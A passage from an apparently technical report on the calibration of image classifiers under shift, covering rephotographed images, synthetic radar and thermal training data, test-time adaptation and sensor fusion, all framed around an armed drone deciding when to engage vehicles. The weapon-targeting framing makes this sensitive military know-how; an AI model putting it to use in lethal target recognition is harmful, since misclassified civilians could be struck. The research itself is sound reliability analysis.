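Most of these tests alter an image after a camera has recorded it. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, instead varied the lighting and the camera settings. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed them again with the room lights on or off, changing the ISO (the sensor's sensitivity to light), shutter speed and aperture. They collected 202,000 pictures.

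A standard 50-layer network classified 86.3% of the original test photographs correctly. Its accuracy averaged 50.2% across the 27 manual settings and two lighting conditions, and reached 80.1% with the best setting. With the camera's automatic exposure it was only 32.2%, because that function is designed to produce pictures people find pleasing. A model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 84.3% with automatic exposure, down from 94.7% on the original photographs. Switching the lights on or off changed accuracy by up to 18 percentage points at the same camera setting. A drone that passes its tests with one exposure program may therefore behave very differently after a camera software update.

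The study also casts doubt on using digital distortions as a substitute for real image degradation. Training with two strong digital distortions raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on the rephotographed images from 50.4% to 49.1%. Adding real pictures taken with varied settings to the basic training raised accuracy on such images from 49.6% to 55.8%.

Baek and colleagues checked whether various scores rose and fell with accuracy from one setting to the next, but they did not measure calibration. The highest softmax probability tracked accuracy fairly well. Newer methods designed to detect unknown objects did worse, and one of them, ViM, accepted many misclassified pictures at settings where accuracy was near zero. These results are more favorable to the highest softmax probability than those of the cloud experiment, but they concern only the ordering of the settings.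 A score can fall whenever accuracy falls and still be far too high.

Unlike a vehicle in a field, a screen emits its own light. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) addresses this difference with 192,000 photographs of objects that do not emit light, taken under more varied lighting.

Changes of location have increased calibration error less than heavy cloud has. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated their camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore. The calibration error was 10.1% without correction, 8.5% with temperature scaling and 6.3% with Platt scaling. In their main experiment, which mixed cities in training, the errors under normal conditions were 5.3% with temperature scaling and 4.0% with Platt scaling. The training sets differed, so the move to Singapore accounts for only part of the increase. Both cities also have paved roads and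 ordinary traffic, so the change between them is smaller than the change a drone faces when it moves from desert to forest.

Uncertainty can also rise appropriately on new terrain. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes a walking robot whose model had trained only on flat ground and at a limited range of speeds. The model's uncertainty was low in those conditions and rose on unseen terrain or at unseen speeds. It tracked the robot's foot-placement errors more closely when the model received the commanded speed as well as the shape of the ground. The robot has an advantage over the drone because its ground measurements clearly show roughness, which directly affects the task. A camera image of a truck in front of unfamiliar trees contains no similarly simple cue.

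### Why the scores stay high

One cause of trouble lies in the first step of processing. Engineers subtract the average brightness $\mu$ of the training images from every pixel value $x$ and divide by their spread $\sigma$:

$$\hat x = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, with $\mu = 0.40$ and $\sigma = 0.20$. After normalisation, the network learns from inputs with an average of 0 and a spread of 1. Fog that replaces half of every pixel's value with white raises the average to 0.70 and halves the spread to 0.10. The drone still uses the old $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the network receives inputs with an average of 1.5 and a spread of 0.5. Many networks contain further normalising layers that use averages stored during training, and these can pass the mismatch on.

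Lehmann and colleagues corrupted their images before this step because a system in use has only its old statistics, but they did not measure how much of the error came from the resulting mismatch. The mismatch explains unusual inputs better than it explains high confidence scores, since unusual inputs could just as well produce logits that are close together, and therefore low scores.

A mathematical property of common networks points more directly to high scores. Matthias Hein and colleagues set it out in 2019. A network with ReLU units is a patchwork of linear functions, one for each combination of active and inactive units. If an input moves away from the training data in a straight line, the combination eventually stops changing. From then on every logit changes at a constant rate with the distance $t$, and with two classes the margin between them is

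$$m(t) = ct + d,$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants. Unless $c$ happens to be zero, the score approaches 1 as $t$ grows, although the input resembles the training data less and less. With $c = 0.5$ and $d = 0$, the score is 0.62 at a distance of 1, 0.95 at 6 and 0.99 at 10. A temperature of 1.5 only postpones the problem: the score then reaches 0.95 at a distance of 9.

The same reasoning suggests why the Gaussian-process classifier was less overconfident under cloud. In the version that worked, both the logits and the spread of plausible logits grow in proportion to distance from the training data, so the averaged score levels off below 1. But the theorem concerns inputs arbitrarily far from that data, while pixel values cannot go beyond black and white. Fog also makes an image more uniformly grey, which need not move it far from the training data. The theorem therefore shows that very high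 scores are possible on strange inputs, but not that fog or any other particular condition leads to them.

Lehmann and colleagues propose almost the opposite mechanism, in which the features change too little. If an encoder is trained to ignore small disturbances, it may produce nearly the same features for a cloudy image as for a clear one. The features then give the classifier no indication of the cloud, so its score stays high.

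To test this, they measured how well each encoder preserved the arrangement of images in feature space when the images were damaged, on a scale where 1 means no change. The satellite-trained encoders averaged 0.82 and the photograph-trained ones 0.61. Encoders that preserved the arrangement better also tended to lose more calibration. This correlation was positive in all 15 combinations of damage and grade, with a median of 0.39, and was statistically significant in six. In the satellite-trained group, scores had almost no relation to how far an image's features had moved (a correlation of −0.07, against −0.17 in the other group).

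The same experiment contains evidence against this account. The Panopticon encoder was rigid, at 0.79, yet it had the smallest share of confident errors among images whose features had moved a lot. The baseline with untrained filters fits the account even less well. It had not been trained to ignore anything, but its ECE at cloud grade 3 was 65%, higher than that of any trained encoder. Rigid features learned in training are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for severe overconfidence.

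The groups also differed in design, size and training method. Training for photograph encoders often includes blurred and recoloured pictures, which should teach them to ignore blur, yet their features moved more. Lehmann and colleagues present the mechanism as a hypothesis and say a proper test would need encoders that differ only in their training images.

Results from the camera detector also suggest that rigidity is only part of the explanation. As Beemelmanns and colleagues increased the brightness, the network's features for detected objects became steadily less typical of the training data, but the ordinary score reflected this change poorly.

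Long training, which Guo and colleagues linked to overconfidence in 2017, also changes a network's features. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, followed a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 through 200 passes over the training data. After 60 passes, the features formed a clear cluster for each class, with low-confidence images along the boundaries, and the ECE was at its lowest. By the end, accuracy was slightly higher, the clusters were tighter and the low-confidence features had almost disappeared. A foggy image that such a network places near any cluster will probably get a high confidence score. But these calibration figures come from images like those in the training set, so they do not show whether stopping earlier would make the drone's network less confident in fog.

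## Classifiers trained on synthetic sensor imagery

The networks in the cloud and snow tests were trained on real images, but there are often too few of these to train a military recogniser. Taking radar images of a foreign vehicle requires obtaining the vehicle and flying a radar past it. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, which describes a US Air Force dataset, says that the standard research collection, MSTAR, is over 20 years old, probably because such flights are expensive. Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, attribute the lack of large labelled collections of thermal images to confidentiality. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, list better and larger datasets among the field's three main needs.

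Training also requires a very large number of images, because a vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing angle, the radar's settings, the ground, and the positions of the turret, doors and fuel tanks. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, consider it infeasible to measure every combination. Their simulator, partly funded by the French defence ministry, produced 21,600 images of ten vehicles in about seven minutes on one graphics card. The images cover every half degree around each vehicle at three viewing heights.

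### Making a synthetic image

Synthetic aperture radar sends pulses from a moving aircraft and combines the echoes into a picture. Engineers simulate these pictures starting from a 3D model of a vehicle made of small flat facets, each assigned a material. The simulator shoots rays at the model, follows them as they bounce between vehicle and ground, and computes the echo from the last facet each ray hits. It then blurs the result to the radar's resolution and adds noise.

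| Step | Typical simplification | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | One idealised 3D model | Dents, dirt, differences between individual vehicles |
| Scattering | Rays and approximate reflection formulas | Wave effects that only much slower calculations capture |
| Background | Flat, empty ground with uniform roughness | Slopes, rocks, plants, changes of soil |
| Sensor | A single antenna position, in fast simulators | Shadowing and defocusing that develop as the aircraft moves |

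Small errors in the vehicle model matter because the radar's wavelength is only about 3 centimetres, so SAMPLE's makers matched even hatches and small pieces of equipment to photographs of the real vehicles. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), however, SAMPLE's uniform ground still differs from real ground in its brightness and noticeably in its speckle, the grain that overlapping echoes produce in radar images. SAMPLE's makers hoped that recognisers would learn to ignore the background, but training on a background that never varies does little to teach a network to ignore it.

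Simulating a thermal image requires a heat model instead of the scattering model. The simulator estimates each surface's temperature from the effects of the engine, sun, air and wind, calculates the radiation emitted, subtracts what the air absorbs, and applies the camera's blur and noise. The surface temperatures depend on the vehicle's recent history. A tank that has driven for an hour has a hot engine deck and hot tracks, while one that stood still all night may be nearly as cold as the ground. Mud also changes how much heat a surface emits.

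A change in distance to the target can also make a detector less accurate. Safdar and colleagues trained a detector on real thermal videos of four vehicles at 1 to 2.5 kilometres. Its detection score was 0.996 out of 1 at those distances but 0.377 at 3 kilometres. A simulator can render targets at any distance, so it could supply the missing training images if it correctly models targets a few pixels wide.

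### Calibration to the simulator

Engineers with few real images usually validate the network on simulated images that they kept out of training. Those images come from the same 3D models, ground and noise as the training set. A low ECE on them shows that the scores are calibrated for simulated images, but the drone needs them to be calibrated for real ones. How far error rates can differ between the two depends on how much the images overlap. If $\mathbb{P}_{\text{sim}}$ and $\mathbb{P}_{\text{real}}$ are probabilities over simulated and real images, then for any event $A$, such as a wrong answer with a score of at least 0.95,

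$$\bigl|\mathbb{P}_{\text{real}}(A)-\mathbb{P}_{\text{sim}}(A)\bigr| \le d,$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance. It is 0 if simulated and real images have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. When a computer can easily tell simulated images from real ones, $d$ is close to 1 and the bound permits almost any error rate. The network may still work, because the visible difference may not affect its answers, but a simulated test cannot rule out failure.

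Camus and colleagues tried to make a simulated test set more realistic by adding new ground surfaces and small pixel changes chosen to mislead the network. Accuracy averaged 93.6% on this test set and about 87% on measured images. If the network's confidence scores matched its accuracy on the simulated images, they would be almost seven percentage points too high on measured ones.

An easy validation set can also make recalibration harmful. The NLL of one image with true class $y$, after division by a temperature $T$, is

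$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{(z_j-z_y)/T}\Bigr).$$

If the network classifies every validation image correctly, every difference $z_j-z_y$ is negative, and lowering $T$ always lowers the NLL. Minimising the NLL therefore pushes $T$ towards zero and every score towards 1. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) reports this with real radar images. The network made no validation errors, the fitted temperature was 0.03, and the ECE on test images rose from 1.1% to 2.1%.

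At a temperature of 1, the drone's logits of 5, 2, 1 and 0 give a top score of 0.93, so it holds fire. A temperature of 0.5 would raise that score to 0.997, and the drone would engage. Simulated data makes this failure more likely because the validation images closely resemble the training images.

### What radar experiments have measured

Calibration can fail badly even when a network is trained on real images of the right vehicles. Lee and Kim trained three networks of different designs on MSTAR, a dataset of real airborne radar images of military vehicles. The training images were taken with the radar pointed 15 degrees below horizontal, and the test images at 17 and 30 degrees. The networks' expected calibration errors (ECE) were 1.1%, 3.4% and 18.3%. The worst-calibrated network had near-perfect validation accuracy but classified only 76% of test images correctly, down from 93% one epoch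 earlier. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 16.9%, and a Gaussian process correction that also used the network's internal features reduced it to 8.5%.

SAMPLE pairs some of the MSTAR images with simulated copies, and its public part has 1,345 pairs showing ten vehicle types. In its makers' tests, a standard network trained on measured images classified other measured images almost perfectly, but the same kind of network trained on simulated images did far worse. *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich et al., 2021) then combined several techniques that help networks generalise. According to Camus and colleagues, this raised accuracy on SAMPLE's measured images to almost 95% without any measured images in training.

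That test was unusually favourable. SAMPLE's simulations use computer models of the same vehicles that appear in the measured images, and *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that the simulations cover only viewing directions from 10 to 80 degrees. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that SAMPLE's makers shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated counterpart, which nobody can do for an unknown vehicle in the field. In a slightly less favourable test, the same techniques' accuracy fell to 66%. Camus and colleagues' 2026 result of 87% is more relevant to the drone, because they used one ready-made 3D model from the internet for each vehicle and did not adjust it to the test images.

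These SAMPLE and simulator results are all accuracies. A network that is right on 87% of images can have an average confidence of 0.87 or 0.99, so the results do not show how often the network is wrong when its confidence is above 0.95.

*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared calibration using everyday photographs. Networks trained on synthetic images were generally worse calibrated than those trained on real ones when tested on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that networks often misclassify. The paper suggests that the synthetic-trained networks avoided this problem on more ordinary photographs because the image generator had learned from similar ones on the web. A radar simulator built from physical formulas lacks this source of realism because it does not learn from real images.

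### A simulated arena and its physical copy

In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) compared the calibration of search-and-rescue (SAR) models in simulation and reality. They used 505 computer renderings of a disaster-training arena and 735 photographs of the same arena after it was built. They tested two networks from an existing rescue robot. One classifies small image patches as ground, grass, gravel or wood. The other, a segmenter, outlines and labels regions of the image and leaves the rest unlabelled.

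| Measure | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Patch classifier, accuracy | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| Patch classifier, ECE | 38.5% | 40.3% |
| Segmenter, accuracy where scored | 54.0% | 98.5% |
| Segmenter, ECE where scored | 44.8% | 3.5% |
| Segmenter, share of pixels labelled | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The patch classifier was extremely overconfident in both settings, with an average score of about 0.98 or 0.99. Its ECE was 1.8 points higher on real images, but the difference is not statistically reliable. Treating all patches as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.5 to 3.2 points, but accounting for the similarity of patches from the same image widens it to −2.2 to 5.9.

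The segmenter appeared to improve because it labelled fewer pixels. It left 99% of the pixels in real images unlabelled, so its accuracy and ECE covered only the remaining 1%. Argüello Ron and colleagues therefore recommend reporting calibration together with what they call emission coverage, the share of the scene that a network labels.

They also fitted corrections on simulated images and applied them unchanged to real ones. For the patch classifier, a temperature of 12 cut the real ECE from 40.3% to 6.7%, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence score to accuracy, cut it to 7.1%. For the segmenter, a temperature of 19 raised the real ECE from 3.5% to 64.2%. Its evaluated answers were still right 98.5% of the time, but their average confidence score was only about 0.34. The correction worked where the network was about equally overconfident on simulated and real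 images, and engineers need labelled real images to check this.

The visual difference between simulated and real images was a poor predictor of whether the patch classifier's correction would transfer. The correction transferred even though a simple classifier, using only average colours and their spread, separated the two kinds of image almost perfectly. It ranked a random image of one kind above a random image of the other 99.9% of the time, which implies a $d$ of at least 0.95. The match between the two arenas may have helped the correction transfer, and drone engineers rarely have an exact copy of the battlefield.

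Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration data to produce sets of possible classes that include the true class at a chosen rate. When Argüello Ron and colleagues calibrated the standard method on simulated images, it returned all five of the patch classifier's output classes for every patch. These sets always included the true class but were useless because they ruled nothing out. The same thing happened on simulated test images, so shift was not the cause. The classifier gave almost all its probability to one class, which made 87% of the calibration values practically identical and left no useful cutoff.

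An adaptive version, which adjusts the cutoff after each prediction, did better. With a target of 95%, its sets included the true class for 95.7% of real images and contained 4.2 classes on average. With a target of 80%, they included the true class for 80.6% of images and averaged 2.5 classes. However, this version needs the true class after each prediction, which is rarely available to a drone in flight.

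### Randomised simulation

Engineers can vary whatever the simulator may have got wrong, so that the network cannot rely on it. Camus and colleagues randomly changed the resolution, background clutter, sensor noise and vehicle position each time an image came up in training. They also added small pixel changes chosen to mislead the network. They then examined the effect of the ground, because radar waves that bounce between ground and vehicle change the vehicle's appearance:

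| Ground in the training images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| No bounces between ground and vehicle | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| One rough surface (nine tried) | 82.3% to 86.4% |
| All nine rough surfaces, mixed | 86.5% |

Mixing the surfaces did no better than using the best single surface, but it removes the need to test on measured images to find that surface. The mixture still covers only the features that engineers think to vary. Camus and colleagues have yet to rotate the turrets or add and remove fuel tanks. As far as they know, all the MSTAR vehicles stood in the same field.

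They did not measure calibration, and randomisation could improve or worsen it. A network trained on harder images tends to give lower confidence scores, which would reduce overconfidence on real images of similar difficulty. If the randomised images are harder than the real ones, a temperature fitted to the randomised images could make the scores on real images too low.

### Adding measured images

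Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, tested ensembles and a few real images on an extended version of SAMPLE. They trained 25 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The last two columns give the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen unknown vehicle as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one.

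| Training images | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble of 25 | Unknown vehicles, one network | Unknown vehicles, ensemble of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 43% | 35% | 82% | 80% |
| Synthetic and 250 measured | 86% | 92% | 91% | 95% |

The measured images doubled the accuracy of a single network, although there were only about 19 for each vehicle type used in training. The ensemble helped only when its networks were trained on some measured images, because without them all 25 networks share the simulator's errors, which averaging cannot remove. Part of the drop from 43% to 35% may be chance, since the 43% comes from one network. The measured training and test images also came from the same collection, so 250 images from one region might help much less in another.

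Flynn and colleagues did not measure calibration either. Higher accuracy reduces overconfidence only if the scores do not rise along with it.

Engineers can instead use some of the measured images to correct the scores. Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, used a small amount of measured data for both training and calibration, and built prediction sets from the calibrated scores. The calibration images need to be kept out of training, because a network may classify its own training images perfectly, and fitting the temperature to those would push it towards zero. With 250 measured images, engineers might train on 200 and fit the temperature on the other 50. If the network classifies 92% of those 50 correctly, the temperature depends heavily on four errors.

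## Models that adapt themselves in the field

Labelled images from a new area are scarce, but a drone on patrol constantly records images without labels. Test-time adaptation uses these unlabelled images to change the network while it is in service. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that update normalisation layers, text prompts, small add-on modules or all the weights. Each method needs a substitute for labels, and the two main ones are the statistics of the incoming images and the network's own confidence.

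### New normalisation statistics

The simpler form of adaptation leaves the trained weights unchanged. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which normalise their inputs using means and variances stored during training. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020), Nado, Padhy and colleagues replaced these stored values with ones computed from the current batch of test images.

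The earlier fog example shows why this can work. There, fog turned a pixel of value $x$ into $0.5x+0.5$, which moved the average from 0.40 to 0.70 and the spread from 0.20 to 0.10. With the new figures, normalisation gives

$$\frac{(0.5x+0.5)-0.70}{0.10}=\frac{x-0.40}{0.20},$$

which is exactly the clear-weather input. New statistics can undo any uniform change in brightness and contrast. They cannot remove random noise or fog that thickens with distance.

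Accuracy and calibration both improved on artificially damaged photographs. Ensembles improved too, and their Brier scores on CIFAR-10-C hardly varied with the severity of the damage. Nado and colleagues suggest that the new statistics bring unusual internal values back into the range seen in training, and into parts of that range where the network gives uncertain answers. The method had mixed results on pre-trained networks and seemed to do less well under natural shifts, and both limits matter for a drone.

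### Minimising entropy

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) computes new normalisation statistics for each batch, classifies the images and measures the average entropy of the predictions. It adds a second step, which adjusts the scale and shift settings in the normalisation layers, less than 1% of all weights, to lower that entropy. The adjusted settings apply from the next batch on.

Tent relies on the observation that a model's confident answers on damaged images are more often right than its hesitant ones. Because the model uses the same settings for all images, a change that makes it more certain about easy cases may also correct its answers on doubtful ones. At the highest severity grade, the error on CIFAR-10-C was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with new normalization statistics alone and 14.3% with Tent. On CIFAR-100-C, it was 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. The new statistics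 accounted for more than four fifths of the improvement on both datasets.

The entropy step also pushes scores up, whether or not the answers deserve it. With two classes, let $z$ be the margin in favour of the predicted class and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ its score. The entropy is $H=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = p(1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

This is negative for every positive margin, so lowering the entropy means raising $z$. At a score of 0.70, the margin is 0.85 and the gradient is −0.18, so a step of size 1 raises the margin to 1.03 and the score to 0.74. The formula does not include the true class, so a civilian lorry that the network scores 0.70 for "military" gets the same increase in margin as a real military truck with that score. The increase in margin is largest at a score of about 0.82, which is in the range where the drone abstains.

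In practice, each step changes settings shared by all the images, so the confidence score for an individual image can still fall. But the objective does not tie confidence to accuracy, and a network that gave every image the same class with a score of 1 would satisfy it perfectly.

### Measured effects on calibration

In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked Tent's calibration error on CIFAR-10 images with one fixed kind of random noise. The error rose steadily to about three times its starting value. The conditions did not change during the test, so Tent's updates were the likely cause.

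*MIRA* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the opposite. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent raised accuracy from 53.6% to 67.8% and lowered ECE from 21.1% to 6.9%. However, these figures compare Tent with a network that never adapted, whereas Nam and colleagues compared the beginning of adaptation with its end. Probably the new statistics remove much of the overconfidence at once and the entropy steps then bring some of it back. Consistent with this, doubling the strength of Tent's entropy loss on ImageNet-C raised accuracy from 34.2% to 36.6% but also raised ECE from 6.4% to 7.3%. Overconfidence is not inevitable, though, since in artificial fog Tent left one network overconfident and another underconfident.

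ECE can also stay the same while the accuracy of answers with a given score changes. Nam and colleagues tested a fixed network on images with 15 kinds of damage in turn. The ECE was about 20% for both the first and the last thousand images, but the reliability curves, which plot accuracy against score, differed greatly. For example, answers scored 0.95 might be right 75% of the time in one condition and 90% in another, but the average gap would be the same if the second condition had larger gaps at other scores. On CIFAR-100-C, with a temperature fitted before deployment, the average ECE across several adaptation methods and networks was 13.8% when the damage stayed the same and 44.4% when it kept changing. On the other two benchmarks, ECE was no higher in changing conditions than in steady ones.

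Their own correction replaces the score with the share of altered images that keep the original class. It treats the average and spread of each channel in the network's first layer as the image's style, and the remaining pattern as its content. The software makes 20 versions of the image with randomly altered style, so if 18 keep the class, the score is 0.90. It also distorts the content. If the class still doesn't change, the network is probably not responding to the object, and the software lowers the score.

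The method's expected calibration error (ECE) was on average 13.0 percentage points lower than that of the other calibration methods tested. The difference was 10.4 points in steady conditions and 15.6 in changing ones, and the method ranked first in 63 of 72 settings. With Tent on a 50-layer network and steady CIFAR-10-C corruption, its ECE was 6.4%, against 22.7% for a fixed temperature and 16.3% for dropout. For the drone, the new score would be rather coarse. At least 19 of the 20 style versions must agree before the score can reach 0.95, so a change in one or two predictions can determine whether the drone fires. At 20 milliseconds a run, the style versions alone would take about 400 milliseconds.

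### The same sharpening in vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from captioned images and classify a new image by comparing it with a written description of each class. Two studies from August 2026 examined how adaptation affects these models' scores.

In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) isolated the images on which CLIP gave the same answer before and after adaptation. These made up 61% to 90% of ImageNet-A, depending on the adaptation method. Accuracy on these images could not change, but average confidence rose by 9 to 30 points and ECE by 9 to 20 points.

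Their remedy keeps the adapted answer but limits its confidence. If adaptation has lowered the entropy of a prediction, the software finds the temperature that restores the original entropy for that image. These are averages over four variants of ImageNet:

| Adaptation method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with entropy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 5.0% | |
| Stored examples (TDA) | 58.5% | 10.9% | 5.6% |
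| Prompt tuning (TPT) | 59.8% | 12.1% | 5.6% |
| Prototype shifting (TPS) | 63.2% | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| Prototype evolution (DPE) | 63.9% | 22.4% | 6.7% |
| Logit adjustment (DLAE) | 64.1% | 21.5% | 6.7% |

With only two classes, the corrected score is the lower of the scores before and after adaptation. If a lorry's score for "military" rose from 0.70 to 0.96, the correction returns it to 0.70 and the drone holds fire. But entropy does not depend on which class scores higher. If adaptation turned "civilian" at 0.97 into "military" at 0.97, the correction would change nothing and the drone would engage.

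The method also depends on good original scores. CLIP's average error here was only 5%, whereas the satellite-trained encoders in Lehmann and colleagues' cloud tests were overconfident by 40 points at grade 3. Restoring their original entropy would restore that overconfidence. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, the correction restored CLIP's underconfidence. One adaptation method had reduced the ECE there from 5.1% to 1.7%, and the correction raised it to 5.4%.

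*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective used in test-time prompt tuning. The standard method makes altered copies of one image, such as crops, and adjusts the text prompt to lower the entropy of their averaged prediction. Over ten datasets, the standard method raised CLIP's accuracy from 63.4% to 64.6% and its ECE from 4.7% to 11.7%. Entropy fell by an average of 0.50 for right answers and 0.44 for wrong ones, much as one would expect from the gradient formula.

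The new objective trains the model to match its prediction for the original image to the average prediction over the image's copies. If the predictions for the copies differ, the average stays uncertain, and so does the prediction for the original. Accuracy reached 65.7% with an ECE of 3.7%. On a set of texture photographs, the average confidence of wrong answers was 0.36, compared with 0.61 under standard tuning. Because the copies all come from one picture, the fog may still cause the same mistake in every copy.

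### Conditions on patrol

Most of these experiments give the software large, well-mixed batches of images. Wang and colleagues used shuffled batches of 64 or 128, but a drone may record only four vehicles in an hour. The error in an average over $n$ independent images shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an average over four vehicles is off by about half the standard deviation between images. Successive frames of one truck do not help much, because they are nearly identical.

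Long runs of one class are more dangerous. Suppose an internal value averages 2 for military vehicles and 0 for civilian ones, with a spread of 0.5 within each class. With equal numbers of both, the overall average is 1 and the spread is 1.12, so normalisation gives a typical military vehicle +0.89. If the drone then flies along a queue of civilian cars, the average becomes 0 and the spread 0.5. Assuming the values follow a bell curve, nearly one car in five now scores above +0.89, so the next layer receives a higher value for it than it did for a typical military vehicle in training. In a column of army trucks, the layer subtracts the signal they all share, and nearly one truck in five scores lower than a typical civilian vehicle did in training.

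Entropy minimization steps may make this worse, since the model can easily become more confident by giving everything in the queue the same label. Some methods add a term that favours balanced classes within a batch. *Multi-modal Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Probabilistic Gaussian Calibration* (2026) does this when adapting several sensors together. The term is wrong when the batch really is a queue of cars, because it rewards the model for labelling some of them as military.

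Sudden weather changes cause a different error. A batch that is half clear and half foggy has an average brightness of 0.55 and a spread of 0.22, so after normalization its clear images are too dark, at −0.69, and its foggy ones too bright, at +0.69. Tent's settings also lag by one batch, so when the drone leaves a fog bank, it still uses the adjustments made inside it.

Adaptation can fail if most of the network's initial predictions are wrong. When Wang and colleagues applied a network trained on handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a common safeguard, EATA, which updates the network only on low-entropy predictions. This excludes uncertain predictions but not confident errors, which also have low entropy.

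### The threshold and the certificate

Engineers know the error rate above a threshold of 0.95 only for the kind of scores on which they tested it. Of the 1,000 invented vehicles in the earlier abstention example, 400 scored at least 0.95, and 12 of those answers were wrong. If each margin moved down its own entropy gradient, eight steps of size 1 would raise a score of 0.80 to 0.95. The drone would then act on all 700 answers that began at 0.80 or above, including 42 wrong ones. Selective risk would double from 3% to 6%, even though the images, answers and threshold had not changed.

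A certificate has a similar problem, because it records how one set of weights performed, and the first update replaces those weights. Two drones that start with the same classifier but patrol different valleys end up with different classifiers. Anyone investigating a wrong strike would need the exact weights the drone was using at the time.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore monitor the whole sequence of networks. If $p_k$ is the network after update $k$ and $R_k$ its error rate on the images of that moment, the quantity to watch is

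$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k).$$

There are no labels in the field, so the software uses the network's uncertainty scores to estimate a lower bound on its error rate. Suppose that on stored labelled images, 3% of answers were right but had an uncertainty above a chosen limit. If 20% of answers exceed the limit in the field, the error rate is at least about 17%, before allowing for sampling error. An alarm sounds if the bound exceeds the error rate measured in the original tests by more than an agreed tolerance. The software recomputes the limit on the stored images for each adapted network, because the updates change the uncertainty scores.

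The proof limits false alarms under an assumption about how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, but it does not guarantee that every failure will be caught. Confident errors never exceed the uncertainty limit, so the bound can be far too low when overconfidence is worst. Schirmer and colleagues note that adapted networks sometimes collapse to near-zero accuracy, often without warning. Engineers could also recompute the drone's firing threshold on stored images after each update, but clear-weather images would only show how the adapted network behaves in clear weather.

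### Which updates to allow

Leaving a model unadapted also carries risks. On ImageNet-C, the unadapted 50-layer network that Kim and colleagues tested classified 17.9% of images correctly, with an ECE of 15.4%. Tent raised accuracy to 36.6% and cut the ECE to 4.8%. Their own method, which adds random noise to the last layer and gives less weight to images with unstable or unconfident predictions, reached 39.5% accuracy and an ECE of 3.6%. However, it is sensitive to its settings, and on a smaller network it needed 3.7 times the memory of the unadapted model, compared with 2.2 times for Tent.

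Updating only the statistics is somewhat less accurate than Tent but doesn't push the network towards certainty, so it is better when batches are large and mixed. For a patrol with few vehicles, engineers could compute the statistics beforehand from balanced sets of foggy, snowy and dusty images, test the resulting versions of the network, and let the drone switch only between them. The weights would stay fixed and each version could have its own threshold, but the drone would have to recognise the weather correctly.

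Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, also do most of the learning before deployment. They train small add-on modules to make the internal features of damaged images resemble those of cleaner ones, then freeze the modules. In the field, the software may adjust only the strength of each correction, and resets it afterwards. At the highest severity level of CIFAR-100-C, a version trained without clean images reached an ECE of 9.5% on one network and 5.8% on CLIP, compared with 18.0% and 14.7% for earlier adaptation methods. The software still uses prediction entropy to set the strengths, so some pressure towards overconfidence remains. If the strengths were fixed too, the drone would use the same network throughout its patrol, and engineers could certify that network before the flight.

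## Combining several sensors when one is overconfident

Besides adapting the network behind one sensor, engineers can add a sensor that copes better with bad conditions, such as an infrared camera for night flights, and combine the two outputs. This is called sensor fusion. Many fusion rules give more weight to inputs with lower reported uncertainty, so an overconfident sensor gets more influence than it should. Some sensors provide no uncertainty estimate. According to Kulkarni and Reddy, conventional car radars output only points, and later software has to estimate their quality from indirect signs such as signal strength.

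### Adding log-odds

Suppose the drone has a visible-light camera and an infrared camera, each with its own network that estimates the probability that a vehicle is military. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$. If military and civilian vehicles are equally common, and the two sensors err independently, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, which is the same as adding their logarithms:

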